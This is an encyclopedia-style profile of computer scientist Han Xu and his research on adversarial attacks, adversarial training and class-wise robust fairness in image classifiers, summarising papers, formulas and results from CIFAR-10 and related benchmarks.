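# Han Xu: research on adversarial robustness and fairness, from Michigan State to the University of Arizona

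## Education, the Michigan State laboratory and first papers, to 2021

Han Xu is a computer scientist who studies how machine-learning models fail when someone tampers with their inputs or their training data. He has been an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Arizona since 2024. His best-known work is *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020), which he wrote as a doctoral student at Michigan State University. Its main finding is that adversarial training, the standard way to harden an image classifier against tampering, protects some classes of image far better than others.

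Two other researchers are easy to confuse with him. *MiniCPM* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on small language models, lists as a corresponding author Xu Han of Tsinghua University, whose name is Han Xu in Chinese order, with the family name first. Another Han Xu, a specialist in microscale 3D printing, joined Texas Tech University's industrial engineering department in 2025 (Oliver, *Assistant Professor Han Xu Joins IMSE*, 2025).

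The University of Arizona's *Han Xu* page lists a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Nankai University in China (2016), a master's in statistics from the University of Michigan (2018) and a doctorate in computer science and engineering from Michigan State (2024). Xu co-wrote two statistics papers that appeared in 2019, both on feature screening, which discards variables that probably do not matter before fitting a model. One is an overview of screening methods for brain-imaging data, written with Kevin He and Jian Kang. The other is *Covariance-insured screening*, on which Xu was seventh of eight authors.

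At Michigan State, Xu joined the Data Science and Engineering Lab under Jiliang Tang, who had come to the university in 2016 after a year at Yahoo Labs. Michigan State University's *Jiliang Tang* page lists his interests as graph neural networks (networks that learn from nodes and links, such as papers and their citations) and the safety, robustness and fairness of AI. The DSE Lab's *Lab Introduction* lists adversarial attacks, fairness and learning from small data as separate research areas. Much of Xu's early work combines the first two.

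Most of Xu's collaborators came from the same lab. Xiaorui Liu, another of Tang's students, worked on optimization and co-wrote several of the robustness papers; according to his homepage, *Dr. Xiaorui Liu*, he moved to North Carolina State University in August 2022. Yaxin Li co-led the lab's software library. Wentao Wang shared first authorship with Xu on a later paper about adversarial training with unequal class sizes, and Jie Ren and Pengfei He, whom Xu mentored, later led papers on data protection and poisoning. Anil Jain, whose research includes fingerprint recognition, co-wrote both Xu's first survey and the fairness paper. Jain also sat on the dissertation committee with Charu Aggarwal, Sijia Liu and Yuying Xie. In *On the Interaction Between Machine Learning Robustness and Fairness*, Xu (2024) thanks them and colleagues from an internship at Visa Research.

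### Adversarial examples, adversarial training and three kinds of error

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a set bound, so that a model misclassifies it. For example, if someone stuck a few pieces of tape on a stop sign, a neural network that reads traffic signs from a car's camera might misclassify it, even though a driver would still see a stop sign.

In his dissertation Xu writes the attack as an optimization problem. Take a classifier f, an image x with correct label y, and a loss L, which is a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

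max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y)

The bars denote the size of the change, and ε is the bound on it. For small photographs, a common bound is 8/255 per pixel value, which means that no value may change by more than 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

Solving this exactly is impractical for large networks, so attackers approximate. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It works out, for every pixel, whether raising or lowering the value would increase the loss, and moves each pixel a small step α in that direction. It then pulls back any pixel that has strayed beyond ε, and repeats:

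x(t+1) = Clip[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(f(x(t)), y)) ]

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop:

min over f of the average over x of { max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) }

The trainer takes a small batch of images, runs PGD on them against the current network, adjusts the network to do better on the altered images, and moves on to the next batch, so the attack changes as the network does. With k steps of PGD per image, this takes roughly k times as long as natural training, which is ordinary training on unaltered data.

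Three measures describe the result. Standard error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. Robust error is the share that it gets wrong or can be made to get wrong by a change within the bound. Making no change at all is within the bound, so every standard error is also a robust error. The difference between the two is the boundary error, and it counts inputs that the model classifies correctly until someone perturbs them. (These inputs lie close to the line the model draws between classes, hence the name.)

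In the dissertation's experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a PGD-trained network had an average standard error of 15.5% and an average robust error of 56.4%. The difference, 40.9 points, is the boundary error. A naturally trained network misclassified only about 7% of clean images, but PGD could fool it on every image. Robust error measured with PGD is a lower limit, because a stronger attack might succeed where PGD failed.

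All of these figures are averages, which can look good even when a model does badly on one class. If nine classes of equal size have an error of 5% and the tenth has an error of 50%, the average is 9.5%. Using the traffic signs as an example, Xu explains that a car is not safe if its recognizer is accurate overall but weak on a few particular signs. An attacker would presumably target those signs.

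### First work on attacks and defenses

Xu's work in this field began with a 28-page survey of it, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, published in the International Journal of Automation and Computing in April 2020. Xu, Ma and five colleagues had posted the preprint in September 2019.

They classify attacks by the attacker's goal and knowledge. An evasion attack alters the inputs to a finished model, while data poisoning corrupts the training examples to produce a faulty model. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, as when a fraudster wants a bank's model to rate him a reliable client, and non-targeted if any wrong answer is enough. A white-box attacker can see the model's architecture and parameters, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. In the intermediate grey-box case, the attacker needs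 the model only while training a generator of adversarial examples.

Defenses fall into three groups. Gradient masking hides the gradients that attacks such as PGD use. Robust optimization, which includes adversarial training, changes how the model learns. Detection is meant to spot adversarial inputs so they can be rejected.

The survey judges robust optimization the strongest of these defenses, and its evidence supports that. Xu and colleagues point out that masking confuses attackers without removing the adversarial examples, and that attackers had already broken the main masking methods. They also report that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten detection methods. But they still thought it "irresponsible" to apply adversarial training, a robust optimization method, directly to safety-critical tasks, because it comes with no formal guarantee. The defenses that did offer guarantees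 mostly dealt with very small networks. The survey also mentions a hypothesis that robustness necessarily reduces accuracy, but it does not examine which classes lose accuracy, which Xu studied next.

Graphs raise problems that images do not. A link between two nodes either exists or does not, so an attacker cannot change it slightly. Changing one node also affects the predictions for its neighbours, and the nodes under test are usually present during training, so altering them also poisons the model. In one attack the survey describes, changing 5% of the links in a citation network pushed the misclassification rate above 30%. Researchers had not agreed on what counts as an unnoticeable change to a graph. Changes to text are also discrete, but they can be tiny. Replacing the last letter of "mood" with a capital P made one topic classifier label a world-news story as science.

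Xu's survey covers text much less than images, and the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) described it as mostly about images. *Trustworthy AI* (2021) recommends Xu's survey as a comprehensive introduction, but Tang's associates wrote that recommendation.

The lab turned much of this catalogue into working code. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) introduced *DeepRobust*, a library for PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks. They criticized earlier libraries such as Cleverhans and advertorch for concentrating on attacks and images, and offering little for testing defenses or working with graphs. Li and Wei Jin were the lead developers, and Xu was one of four authors.

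Li, Jin and colleagues (2021) counted 11 attacks and 8 defenses for images in the conference version of *DeepRobust*. The 2020 manual lists another 9 attacks and 4 defenses for graphs. A user can generate adversarial examples with one part of the library, train a hardened model with another, and test the model on the examples with a third. The user can therefore check a defense against attacks other than the one its inventors had in mind. For instance, the library includes thermometer encoding, a defense that masks gradients, and BPDA, an attack that gets around hidden gradients by approximating them. It also supplies graph datasets that an attacker has already altered.

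DeepRobust appears to have a modest, specialized audience. DepScope's *deeprobust* page shows about 252 downloads a week, although that count would miss anyone who copies the code directly, and dates the latest version to July 2024. The changelog on DSE-MSU's *DeepRobust* page records support for the large ImageNet photograph collection in April 2021 and code from at least one outside contributor. From 2022 on, every attack or model it lists is for graphs, including a robust graph network from a 2021 paper that Xu co-wrote with Liu.

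Xu's first attack paper as lead author dealt with meta-learning, in which a model practises on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a handful of examples. Xu, Li and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when someone tampers with those examples in *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily*, which appeared in the proceedings of the 2021 SIAM data-mining conference. In their tests, the model had to learn five new classes from five images each. The attacker could slightly alter a few of these 25 images but not the images later used to test the model, so the attack is a form of data poisoning.

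After the model learns from the altered set, their algorithm, MetaAttacker, measures the model's loss on the original 25 images, which stand in for test images the attacker cannot see. It traces this loss back through the learning process to the altered pixels and adjusts them as PGD would. It chooses which images to alter by trying each in turn, keeping the most damaging one, and then looking for the image that adds the most damage.

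The main target was MAML, a method that finds a good starting point for a network and then takes a few training steps on the new task. The table gives its test accuracy on Mini-ImageNet, a set of colour photographs.

| Images altered, of 25 | Accuracy after 1 training step | Accuracy after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 66.5% |
| 1 | 48.2% | 56.6% |
| 5 | 25.6% | 40.6% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 22.8% |
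| None, random starting point | 23.4% | 27.5% |

With ten altered images, the model did worse than it would have with no prior training, and its accuracy after one training step was below the 20% expected from guessing. Random noise of the same size on ten images had little effect, and accuracy after one step stayed at 62.2%. More training steps reduced the harm from the altered images.

However, the conditions favoured the attacker, who knew all of the model's parameters and could alter ten images, or 40% of the training data. Xu and colleagues also excluded Mini-ImageNet tasks on which the model had scored 55% or less before any attack. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure damage, but it means the results cover only a selected set of tasks. The result for a single altered image is probably more informative.

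They then attacked one class at a time. Altering all five training images of a class cut MAML's accuracy on that class's test images to around 10%. An attacker could also hurt recognition of one class by altering only the images of another, so that altering dog images made the model worse at recognizing cats. This worked on MAML and on SNAIL, which reads the training examples as a sequence. It hardly worked on Prototypical Networks, which classify an image by comparing it with the examples of each class, probably because altered dog images don't change that model's stored representation of cats. Xu was already measuring damage class by class in September 2020, a month before he and his co-authors posted the fairness paper.

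He also taught the subject at KDD, a leading data-mining conference, three years in a row. In the August 2020 tutorial, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2020) described the field as an arms race in which new attacks keep breaking new defenses, introduced DeepRobust, and ended with open problems. The 2021 tutorial, *Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021), added theory on how robust networks train and generalize differently from ordinary ones, and cited the fairness paper. The csauthors bibliography page *Han Xu* lists a 2022 tutorial on the move from evasion attacks to poisoning attacks.

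## The 2021 finding that adversarial training protects some classes less than others

Xu and Xiaorui Liu shared first authorship of *To be Robust or to be Fair*, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2021. With Yaxin Li, Anil Jain and Jiliang Tang, they asked whether adversarial training helps every class of image equally. They called their goal robust fairness, meaning that a model's standard error and robust error are each about the same in every class.

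### Errors by class

They trained a mid-sized image network, PreAct-ResNet18, on CIFAR-10, once with natural training and once with PGD adversarial training at a bound of 8/255. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each of its ten classes, so no class did worse because it had fewer images. These figures come from the class-by-class table in the paper's appendix, sorted here by robust error.

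| Class | Standard error, natural training | Standard error, PGD training | Robust error, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Truck | 4.3% | 9.5% | 42.3% |
| Plane | 4.0% | 11.7% | 44.9% |
| Horse | 5.2% | 9.8% | 47.0% |
| Frog | 5.1% | 12.6% | 51.5% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Bird | 6.4% | 23.3% | 68.4% |
| Deer | 6.1% | 20.8% | 74.7% |
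| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |

From the 100% of natural training, adversarial training cut robust error by 65.7 points for cars, but by only 17.3 points for cats. Cats also paid more for their smaller gain, since their standard error rose by 23.5 points against 4.3 for cars. All four vehicles did better under attack than all six animals. (The paper's figures for cats vary a little. The main text has 32.8% standard error and 82.4% robust error, and the table of results has 33.8% and 82.7%.)

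The pattern appeared in more than one network and dataset. With a wider network, WRN28, robust error was 29.3% for cars and 77.2% for cats. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, robust error ranged from 38.8% for the digit 1 to 73.7% for the digit 8. Xu and his co-authors saw similar disparities when they measured perturbation size differently, and when they used randomized smoothing, a defense that classifies many noisy copies of an image and offers a guarantee of robustness.

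### Why the harder class loses

Adversarial training usually lowers average accuracy, so the wider gap between classes might be a side effect of a worse model. To separate the gap from the drop in average accuracy, Xu and his co-authors built a mathematical example in which the average hardly changes.

There are two equally common classes, and each input is a list of d numbers. Inputs in class +1 scatter around the centre (η, ..., η), and inputs in class −1 around (−η, ..., −η). Both follow Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions, but the standard deviation of class +1 is K times larger, which makes it the harder class. The best linear classifier simply adds up the coordinates and predicts +1 if the sum is above −b. The paper derives the value of b that minimizes standard error:

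b = g(η) = (K² + 1)/(K² − 1) · dη − K · √( 4d²η²/(K² − 1)² + q·d·σ² )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the easier class, and q = 2 log K/(K² − 1).

If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε, the best attack lowers every coordinate of a +1 input and raises every coordinate of a −1 input by ε. Minimizing robust error is therefore the same as minimizing standard error with both centres moved inward by ε, and the solution is b = g(η − ε). Since g is increasing, b gets smaller and the threshold −b moves up, towards class +1.

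The sums form two bell curves, one wide and one narrow. The best threshold is where they cross, which in an example like the one below is off-centre, nearer the narrow curve. The offset grows with the distance between the centres. The attack brings the centres closer together, so the best threshold moves back towards the middle. The unaltered inputs have not moved, so more of those in the wide class now fall on the wrong side.

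The paper illustrates this with centres at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), variances of 2 and 1, and a bound of 0.5, but it only plots the result. Putting the same values into the formulas gives the following errors.

| | Natural classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the sum | −0.564 | −0.353 |
| Standard error, harder class | 1.12% | 1.48% |
| Standard error, easier class | 0.76% | 0.50% |
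| Standard error, average | 0.94% | 0.99% |
| Robust error, harder class | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| Robust error, easier class | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| Robust error, average | 4.0% | 3.9% |

The average standard error rises by only 0.05 points, while the gap between the classes grows from 0.36 to 0.98 points. So the gap can widen without a worse average, which the example was meant to show.

It is a poor model of CIFAR-10 in other ways, though. Adversarial training makes its harder class less accurate even under attack, whereas every CIFAR-10 class gained some robustness. The easier class also becomes more accurate on unaltered inputs, which happened to no class in CIFAR-10; all of them lost accuracy. The appendix deals with this second mismatch by adding many weak features, whose centres are closer to zero than ε. An attacker can reverse these features, so a robust classifier must ignore them. Both classes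 then lose accuracy, and the harder one loses more.

### Fair Robust Learning

The paper's remedy, Fair Robust Learning (FRL), looks for the model with the lowest robust error that also meets two limits for every class i:

standard error of class i − average standard error ≤ τ₁

boundary error of class i − average boundary error ≤ τ₂

Xu and his co-authors set both tolerances at 5 points in one set of runs and 7 in another. They limited boundary error because a penalty on robust error would push on standard error too. Training then goes as follows:

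1. Start from a network that has already had adversarial training, and set aside 300 training images per class.
2. Measure each class's standard and boundary errors on those images.
3. Give each class two multipliers, which start at zero. If a class exceeds a limit, raise the matching multiplier in proportion to the excess.
4. Train the network further, using the multipliers as extra weights on that class's errors, and go back to step 2.

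This version, called Reweight, works for standard error but not for boundary error, and an experiment on the deer class suggests why. When the researchers gave deer's boundary error up to 4.5 times the normal weight, that error fell but deer's standard error rose, so the extra weight mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other.

A second version, Remargin, instead trains on stronger attacks for classes with a high boundary error, enlarging the bound ε for those classes up to 16/255. For the deer class, this reduced boundary error without raising standard error. The two versions can also run together. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results with a tolerance of 5 points. "Worst" means the class with the highest error of that kind.

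| Training | Average standard error | Worst standard error | Worst boundary error | Average robust error | Worst robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 15.5% | 33.8% | 55.9% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| FRL, Reweight | 16.0% | 22.5% | 54.2% | 57.6% | 73.3% |
| FRL, Remargin | 16.9% | 24.9% | 50.6% | 51.9% | 75.5% |
| FRL, both | 17.0% | 26.8% | 44.5% | 52.7% | 69.5% |

The combined version cut the worst robust error by 13.2 points and raised average standard error by 1.5 points. That looks like a good trade, especially as average robust error also fell. But on the test images, the model exceeded the 5-point tolerance: its worst standard error was 9.8 points above the average, and its worst boundary error was 8.8 points above. An attacker could still fool it on more than two thirds of the images in its weakest class.

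### How far the claim holds

The paper contrasts the unequal robust errors with natural training, where every class has a robust error of 100%. This equality means very little, because a bound of 8/255 is too large for a naturally trained network to resist. A smaller bound might well reveal differences between classes.

In a parallel study, *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) found such differences in ordinarily trained networks. They estimated how far each image lies from the decision boundary, the line at which the model's answer changes, and said that a model shows "robustness bias" if one group's images lie significantly closer to the boundary than the rest. Nobody can compute this distance exactly for a deep network, so they used two attacks to get an upper estimate and randomized smoothing to get a lower one.

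Nanda and colleagues found less robust subgroups in almost every case, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two sets of face photographs. On UTKFace, where the models guessed a person's age range, photographs labelled Black tended to be less robust across all the models, and those labelled Asian more robust. They used the dataset only as a demonstration, and consider guessing age from faces a flawed task. The robustness estimates are rough. On simple models for which the exact distance is known, estimates from attacks had the right direction of bias in 83% of cases, and those from smoothing in 67%.

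*To be Robust or to be Fair* acknowledges this as independent work and stresses that it studies the effects of adversarial training. The two results are consistent. Some classes are easier to attack before any adversarial training, and adversarial training then helps those that were already easier to classify.

Whether adversarial training makes standard errors more unequal depends on the measure. In his dissertation, Xu added a comparison of the standard deviation of the ten class errors, which rose from 2.8 points under natural training to 9.2 under PGD. Because errors were higher in every class, he also divided the standard deviation by the mean error, and this ratio rose only from 0.47 to 0.57. He also tested TRADES, a form of adversarial training with separate penalties for mistakes on clean images and for predictions that change under attack. The ratio was 0.55 with a light penalty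 on changed predictions and 0.49 with a heavy one, which is only slightly higher than under natural training.

In the class table, too, standard error roughly tripled for both cats and cars. Much of the wider gap in standard error therefore comes from errors growing by similar factors in every class, which weakens the idea that adversarial training disproportionately harms the hard classes. The result still matters for safety, as in Xu's traffic-sign example. Xu also divided the disparity between classes by mean accuracy, and that ratio rose from 0.03 to between 0.09 and 0.12.

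The word "fairness" can also mislead, because the classes in the paper are image labels such as "cat" and "truck", not groups of people. The paper warns that a face-recognition system might protect some ethnic groups less than others, but it does not test this. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, also distinguish labels from protected groups, and they tested adversarial training on a standard income dataset. Their naturally trained logistic regression predicted a high income for men more often than for women, by 19.0 points. After adversarial training, the gap was 18.5 points. Under attack, it grew by 4.9 points in the naturally trained model and by 0.7 in the adversarially trained one. This is a gap in predictions, not errors, so it doesn't contradict Xu's result, but it shows that a finding about classes may not carry over to groups of people.

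### Later methods and the remaining gap

Researchers soon proposed alternatives to FRL. In *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022), Sun, Xu and colleagues objected that FRL helps weak classes at the expense of strong ones. (This is Chenye Xu of the company SenseTime, not Han Xu.) Their results support the objection for clean images. When they reran FRL with a tolerance of 7 points, it raised average standard error from 13.4% to 15.1%, although average robust error fell slightly.

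Their own method, BAT, stops each attack at the decision boundary during training and trains on the last version of the image that the network gets right and the first that it gets wrong. Images from easily attacked classes therefore receive smaller perturbations. BAT also discourages the network from favouring particular wrong answers for images near the boundary.

Two other methods select hard images instead of hard classes. One is HAM, which Lin, Ji and colleagues describe in *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023). It runs the first few steps of PGD and drops every image that the network still classifies correctly. It then finishes the attack on the rest and gives most weight to images on which a single step sharply changes the network's output. Lin, Ji and colleagues report in the 2025 journal version that HAM cut training time by 45%. Dropping images at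 random hardly helped the weakest class, so the choice of images seems to matter.

*Fairness is essential for robustness* (Mou, Yue and colleagues, 2024) introduces FairAT, a training method that keeps all the images. Before each round of training, FairAT finds the images with the highest loss and alters them to add variety, for example by blanking out part of the picture.

All three teams reran FRL on CIFAR-10 with similar networks and a PGD attack at 8/255. The table uses the FRL variant with the lowest worst-class robust error in each study.

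| Study | Method | Average robust error | Worst robust error | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *To be Robust or to be Fair* | PGD | 56.4% | 82.7% | 26.3 |
| | FRL | 52.7% | 69.5% | 16.8 |
| Sun and colleagues | PGD | 52.9% | 81.2% | 28.3 |
| | FRL | 51.3% | 76.2% | 24.9 |
| | BAT | 44.5% | 70.3% | 25.8 |
| Lin and colleagues | PGD | 56.6% | 85.5% | 28.9 |
| | FRL | 53.5% | 72.8% | 19.3 |
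| | HAM | 48.1% | 64.2% | 16.1 |
| Mou and colleagues | PGD | 57.0% | 83.8% | 26.8 |
| | FRL | 54.1% | 70.1% | 16.0 |
| | FairAT | 47.7% | 66.0% | 18.3 |

FRL's benefit held up in two of the three reruns and was much smaller in the third. Each new method beat FRL on the weakest class, but mostly by making the whole model more robust. FRL defines fairness as being close to the average, and by that measure BAT and FairAT did slightly worse than FRL, and only HAM did better. HAM's advantage also looks larger in the journal version than it should, because Lin and colleagues compare it with an FRL variant whose worst robust error is 80.1%, although their preprint included a variant at 72.8%.

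Stronger attacks shrink the improvements further. Mou and colleagues repeated their tests with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. The worst-class robust error on CIFAR-10 was then 85.5% for PGD training, 74.6% for FRL and 73.3% for FairAT, so FairAT's lead over FRL fell from 4.1 points to 1.3. On SVHN, switching to AutoAttack raised FRL's average robust error from 44.6% to 64.2%, well above the 53.3% of plain PGD training. The weaker test had made FRL look more robust than it was, at least on that dataset.

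The problem is far worse with more classes. On CIFAR-100, Sun and colleagues reduced the worst-class robust error from 98% to 94%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, FairAT had a worst-class robust error of 98.3% under AutoAttack. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reports results for the worst tenth of classes on these two datasets instead of the worst class, partly because accuracy on the worst class is so low and each class has only 50 to 100 test images.

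There is good evidence that the weakness begins in the data. When Sun and colleagues removed birds, cats, deer and dogs from CIFAR-10 and trained again with PGD, the worst class's robust error fell from 81.2% to 49.3%. Removing four of the strong classes hardly changed it. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, audited 17 publicly available robust models for CIFAR-10 and found that cats were the weakest class in 76% of them. They conclude that the weakness comes from the data, not the training. That goes a little too far, because the audit included no naturally trained models for comparison.

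They also found larger gaps between classes in the more robust models. This may be partly because they measure the gap as a plain difference between scores, which can widen when all the scores rise. Still, general progress in robustness has not closed the gap. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) offers similar evidence. It splits CIFAR-10 into five easy and five hard classes, and its method made both halves more robust.

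## Three further studies and the dissertation, 2021 to 2024

Most real image collections, unlike CIFAR-10, have classes of unequal size. Xu and Wentao Wang studied what adversarial training does when some classes are much rarer than others. With four colleagues, they posted *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting* in 2021, and it appeared at the data-mining conference ICDM in 2022.

### Rare classes

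They kept 5,000 training images for each of five CIFAR-10 classes and only 50 for each of the other five, then tested on equal numbers of all ten. Accuracy on unaltered images was about twice as high for the common classes as for the rare ones after natural training, and about 16 times as high after PGD training. With PGD training, accuracy was zero for three of the five rare classes, including frogs and trucks, which the naturally trained network recognized about 40% and 60% of the time.

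The usual remedy is reweighting, which makes errors on the rare class count for more. Xu describes a test with 5,000 images of cats and 50 of horses. With equal weights, the PGD-trained network classified every image as a cat. When errors on horses counted 150 times as much, accuracy on horses rose to about 60%, but accuracy on cats fell from 100% to 60%. Under attack, accuracy on both classes was about 50%, the same as guessing. So reweighting had moved errors from one class to the other without making the network more robust on average. In natural training, the same weights barely reduced accuracy on cats. The appendix to *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting* reports the same pattern for other pairs of classes.

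The proposed explanation is that adversarial training separates the classes poorly. Suppose that each input is a single number, that the two classes have centres at η and −η, and that both have standard deviation σ. The class at η is K times more common, and errors on the rare class have weight ρ. The best threshold between the classes is then

b = (σ²/2η) · log(ρ/K)

Without reweighting (ρ = 1), the threshold lies towards the rare class. Full reweighting (ρ = K) moves it back to the middle. The distance it moves is proportional to σ²/η, so it is large when the classes overlap. The table shows the errors the formula gives for η = 1 and K = 100.

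| | Common class, no reweighting | Rare class, no reweighting | Both classes, full reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well separated (σ = 0.4) | 0.03% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| Poorly separated (σ = 1) | 0.05% | 90.4% | 15.9% |

When the classes are well separated, reweighting improves performance on the rare class with almost no loss on the common class, but when they are poorly separated, performance on the common class drops sharply. The link to real networks is weaker because it relies on two-dimensional plots of the networks' internal features, in which the classes overlap more after adversarial training.

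The proposed method, Separable Reweighted Adversarial Training (SRAT), is designed to improve the separation directly. It adds a loss term that pulls together the features of adversarial images from the same class and pushes apart those from different classes. Training runs for 200 passes through the data, and reweighting starts only at pass 160, after the features have had time to separate.

The strongest competing method, DRCB-LDAM, also reweights classes late in training and sets a wider safety margin for rare ones. The table compares it with the best version of SRAT, which uses the same margin. In the "abrupt" dataset, five classes have 5,000 images each and five have 50, while in the "gradual" dataset the class sizes decrease step by step from 5,000 to 50.

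| Dataset | Method | Accuracy, all classes | Accuracy, rare classes | Accuracy under PGD, all | Accuracy under PGD, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | DRCB-LDAM | 61.6% | 50.7% | 31.4% | 16.3% |
| | SRAT | 63.1% | 52.7% | 33.5% | 18.9% |
| Gradual | DRCB-LDAM | 62.7% | 57.2% | 31.7% | 22.1% |
| | SRAT | 63.1% | 65.6% | 34.2% | 32.6% |

SRAT helps most on the gradual dataset, where it adds 10.4 points for rare classes under attack. When the largest class is only ten times the size of the smallest, it adds at most 1.6 points on any of these measures. Xu highlights a bigger improvement on the abrupt dataset, from 3.2% to 15.9% for rare classes under attack, but that comparison uses a weaker baseline, and DRCB-LDAM already reached 16.3%. All of these results come from PGD attacks, and a stronger attack might shrink SRAT's lead, as AutoAttack shrank FairAT's.

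### Unusual examples

*How does the Memorization of Neural Networks Impact Adversarial Robust Models?*, which Xu and five co-authors published at KDD in 2023, is about atypical samples. These are correctly labelled examples so unlike the rest of their class that a network can learn them only by memorizing them.

To find atypical samples, Xu used a measure from earlier research. An image's memorization value is the probability that a network classifies it correctly when it was in the training set, minus the probability when it was not. The estimates used 1,000 networks, each trained on a random 70% of the data. With a cut-off of 0.15, atypical samples make up about 11% of CIFAR-10 and 40% of CIFAR-100. A test image counts as atypical if removing one atypical training image makes networks much more likely to misclassify it.

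Xu and his co-authors trained a large network, WRN28, on CIFAR-100 with PGD. The network learned almost all the atypical training images, including their adversarial versions. On atypical test images, its clean accuracy rose to about 41% during training, but its accuracy under attack stayed near 10%. This is likely because robustness takes more examples to learn than ordinary accuracy, and there are only one or a few examples of each kind of atypical image.

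Including all the atypical images in adversarial training also lowered accuracy on typical test images, from 94.7% to 90.2% without an attack and from 55.0% to 50.4% under attack. Including them in natural training caused no such loss.

Xu blames atypical images that resemble another class, such as a round plate that looks like an apple. A network trained to label this plate correctly, even after any small change to the image, may start labelling apples as plates. He supports this with a proof for linear classifiers and two well-separated classes. A classifier can fit one atypical example near the other class and still have at most 1% error on both classes, but if it must also fit every altered version of that example, it misclassifies at least half of the other class. However, the proof assumes that the attack bound is larger than the distance from the atypical example to the centre of the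 other class, so the attacker can in effect turn the odd plate into an average apple. A bound of 8/255 on a photograph is far too small for that, so the proof illustrates the mechanism but doesn't explain the size of the effect.

Xu derived Benign Adversarial Training (BAT) from this. It is different from the Balance Adversarial Training of Sun and colleagues. For each atypical image that the network currently misclassifies, Xu's method multiplies the loss by exp(−α·q), where q is the highest probability the network assigns to any wrong class, so an image counts less when the mistake is more confident. With α = 1, even the most harmful image keeps at least 37% of its weight. A second term separates the features of typical images by class, much as SRAT does.

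Two people labelled 200 atypical images to check the score, and their answers confirmed that it picks out ambiguous ones. They chose the correct class for 96% of the low-scoring images but only 59% of the high-scoring ones. For another 26% of the high-scoring images, they thought both classes likely.

The table gives accuracy on clean images and then under AutoAttack. MART is another method that reweights examples, and ResNet18 is a smaller network than WRN28.

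| Training | CIFAR-100, WRN28 | CIFAR-10, WRN28 | CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 59.7% / 22.5% | 85.6% / 49.4% | 56.9% / 23.6% | 81.9% / 48.1% |
| MART | 56.5% / 23.8% | 83.1% / 52.2% | 51.8% / 24.4% | 80.5% / 49.6% |
| Benign | 62.0% / 24.8% | 86.0% / 50.5% | 59.5% / 24.3% | 82.2% / 48.0% |

On CIFAR-100 with the large network, Benign Adversarial Training beat PGD training by 2.3 points on both measures. It gained less on CIFAR-10, which has far fewer atypical images, and MART was more robust on that dataset. With ResNet18, the advantage under attack nearly disappeared. Xu's explanation is that the smaller network can't always memorize its whole training set, so the method has less harm to undo.

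In the dissertation, Xu presents this study as evidence of unfairness within classes. The method is an odd remedy for that unfairness, because it gives less weight in training to some of the images on which the network already performs worst. The main results are averages over all test images, so they don't show whether the gap between typical and atypical images narrowed.

### Groups of people and poisoned data

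The third study, *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), reverses the question and looks at what happens to models trained to be fair. It also concerns group fairness, meaning equal treatment of groups of people. The study tested linear classifiers on the Adult Census data, where the task is to predict whether someone has a high income. The fairness constraint was an equal true positive rate for women and men, which means the classifier should recognize the same share of high earners in both groups. The fairness score is 1 minus the difference between the two rates. Xu's dissertation lists the paper as submitted to KDD 2024, and it seems to have remained a preprint.

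F-Attack is a data poisoning attack. The attacker adds made-up records, chosen to do the most damage to a classifier that must also satisfy the fairness constraint, and keeps each record fairly close to the centre of its labelled class so that it doesn't stand out. The table gives accuracy, then the fairness score, when the attacker adds 10% to the training data. SEVER is an existing defense that removes examples with an abnormal influence on training, and RFC is the new defense.

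| Added records | No defense | SEVER | RFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% / 0.963 | 81.2% / 0.960 | 81.1% / 0.959 |
| All labelled as women | 76.9% / 0.966 | 77.8% / 0.945 | 80.3% / 0.950 |
| All labelled as men | 79.6% / 0.804 | 77.3% / 0.937 | 80.8% / 0.952 |
| Placed to evade RFC | 79.9% / 0.799 | 77.2% / 0.956 | 80.9% / 0.951 |

Without a defense, the attacker could damage either accuracy or fairness, depending on the sex given in the records. In the worst case, the difference in true positive rates grew from 3.7 to about 20 points.

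Xu and colleagues noticed that the poisoned records look normal among all high earners, for example, but may stand out among high-earning women. Robust Fair Classification (RFC) therefore searches each combination of class and group separately:

1. Find the direction in which the subgroup's records vary most, and score each record by how far it lies along that direction from the subgroup's average.
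2. Mark the most extreme tenth at each end as two sets of suspects.
3. Retrain the fair classifier without each suspect set in turn, and measure its accuracy and fairness on separate validation data.
4. Permanently remove the set whose absence helps most, and start again.

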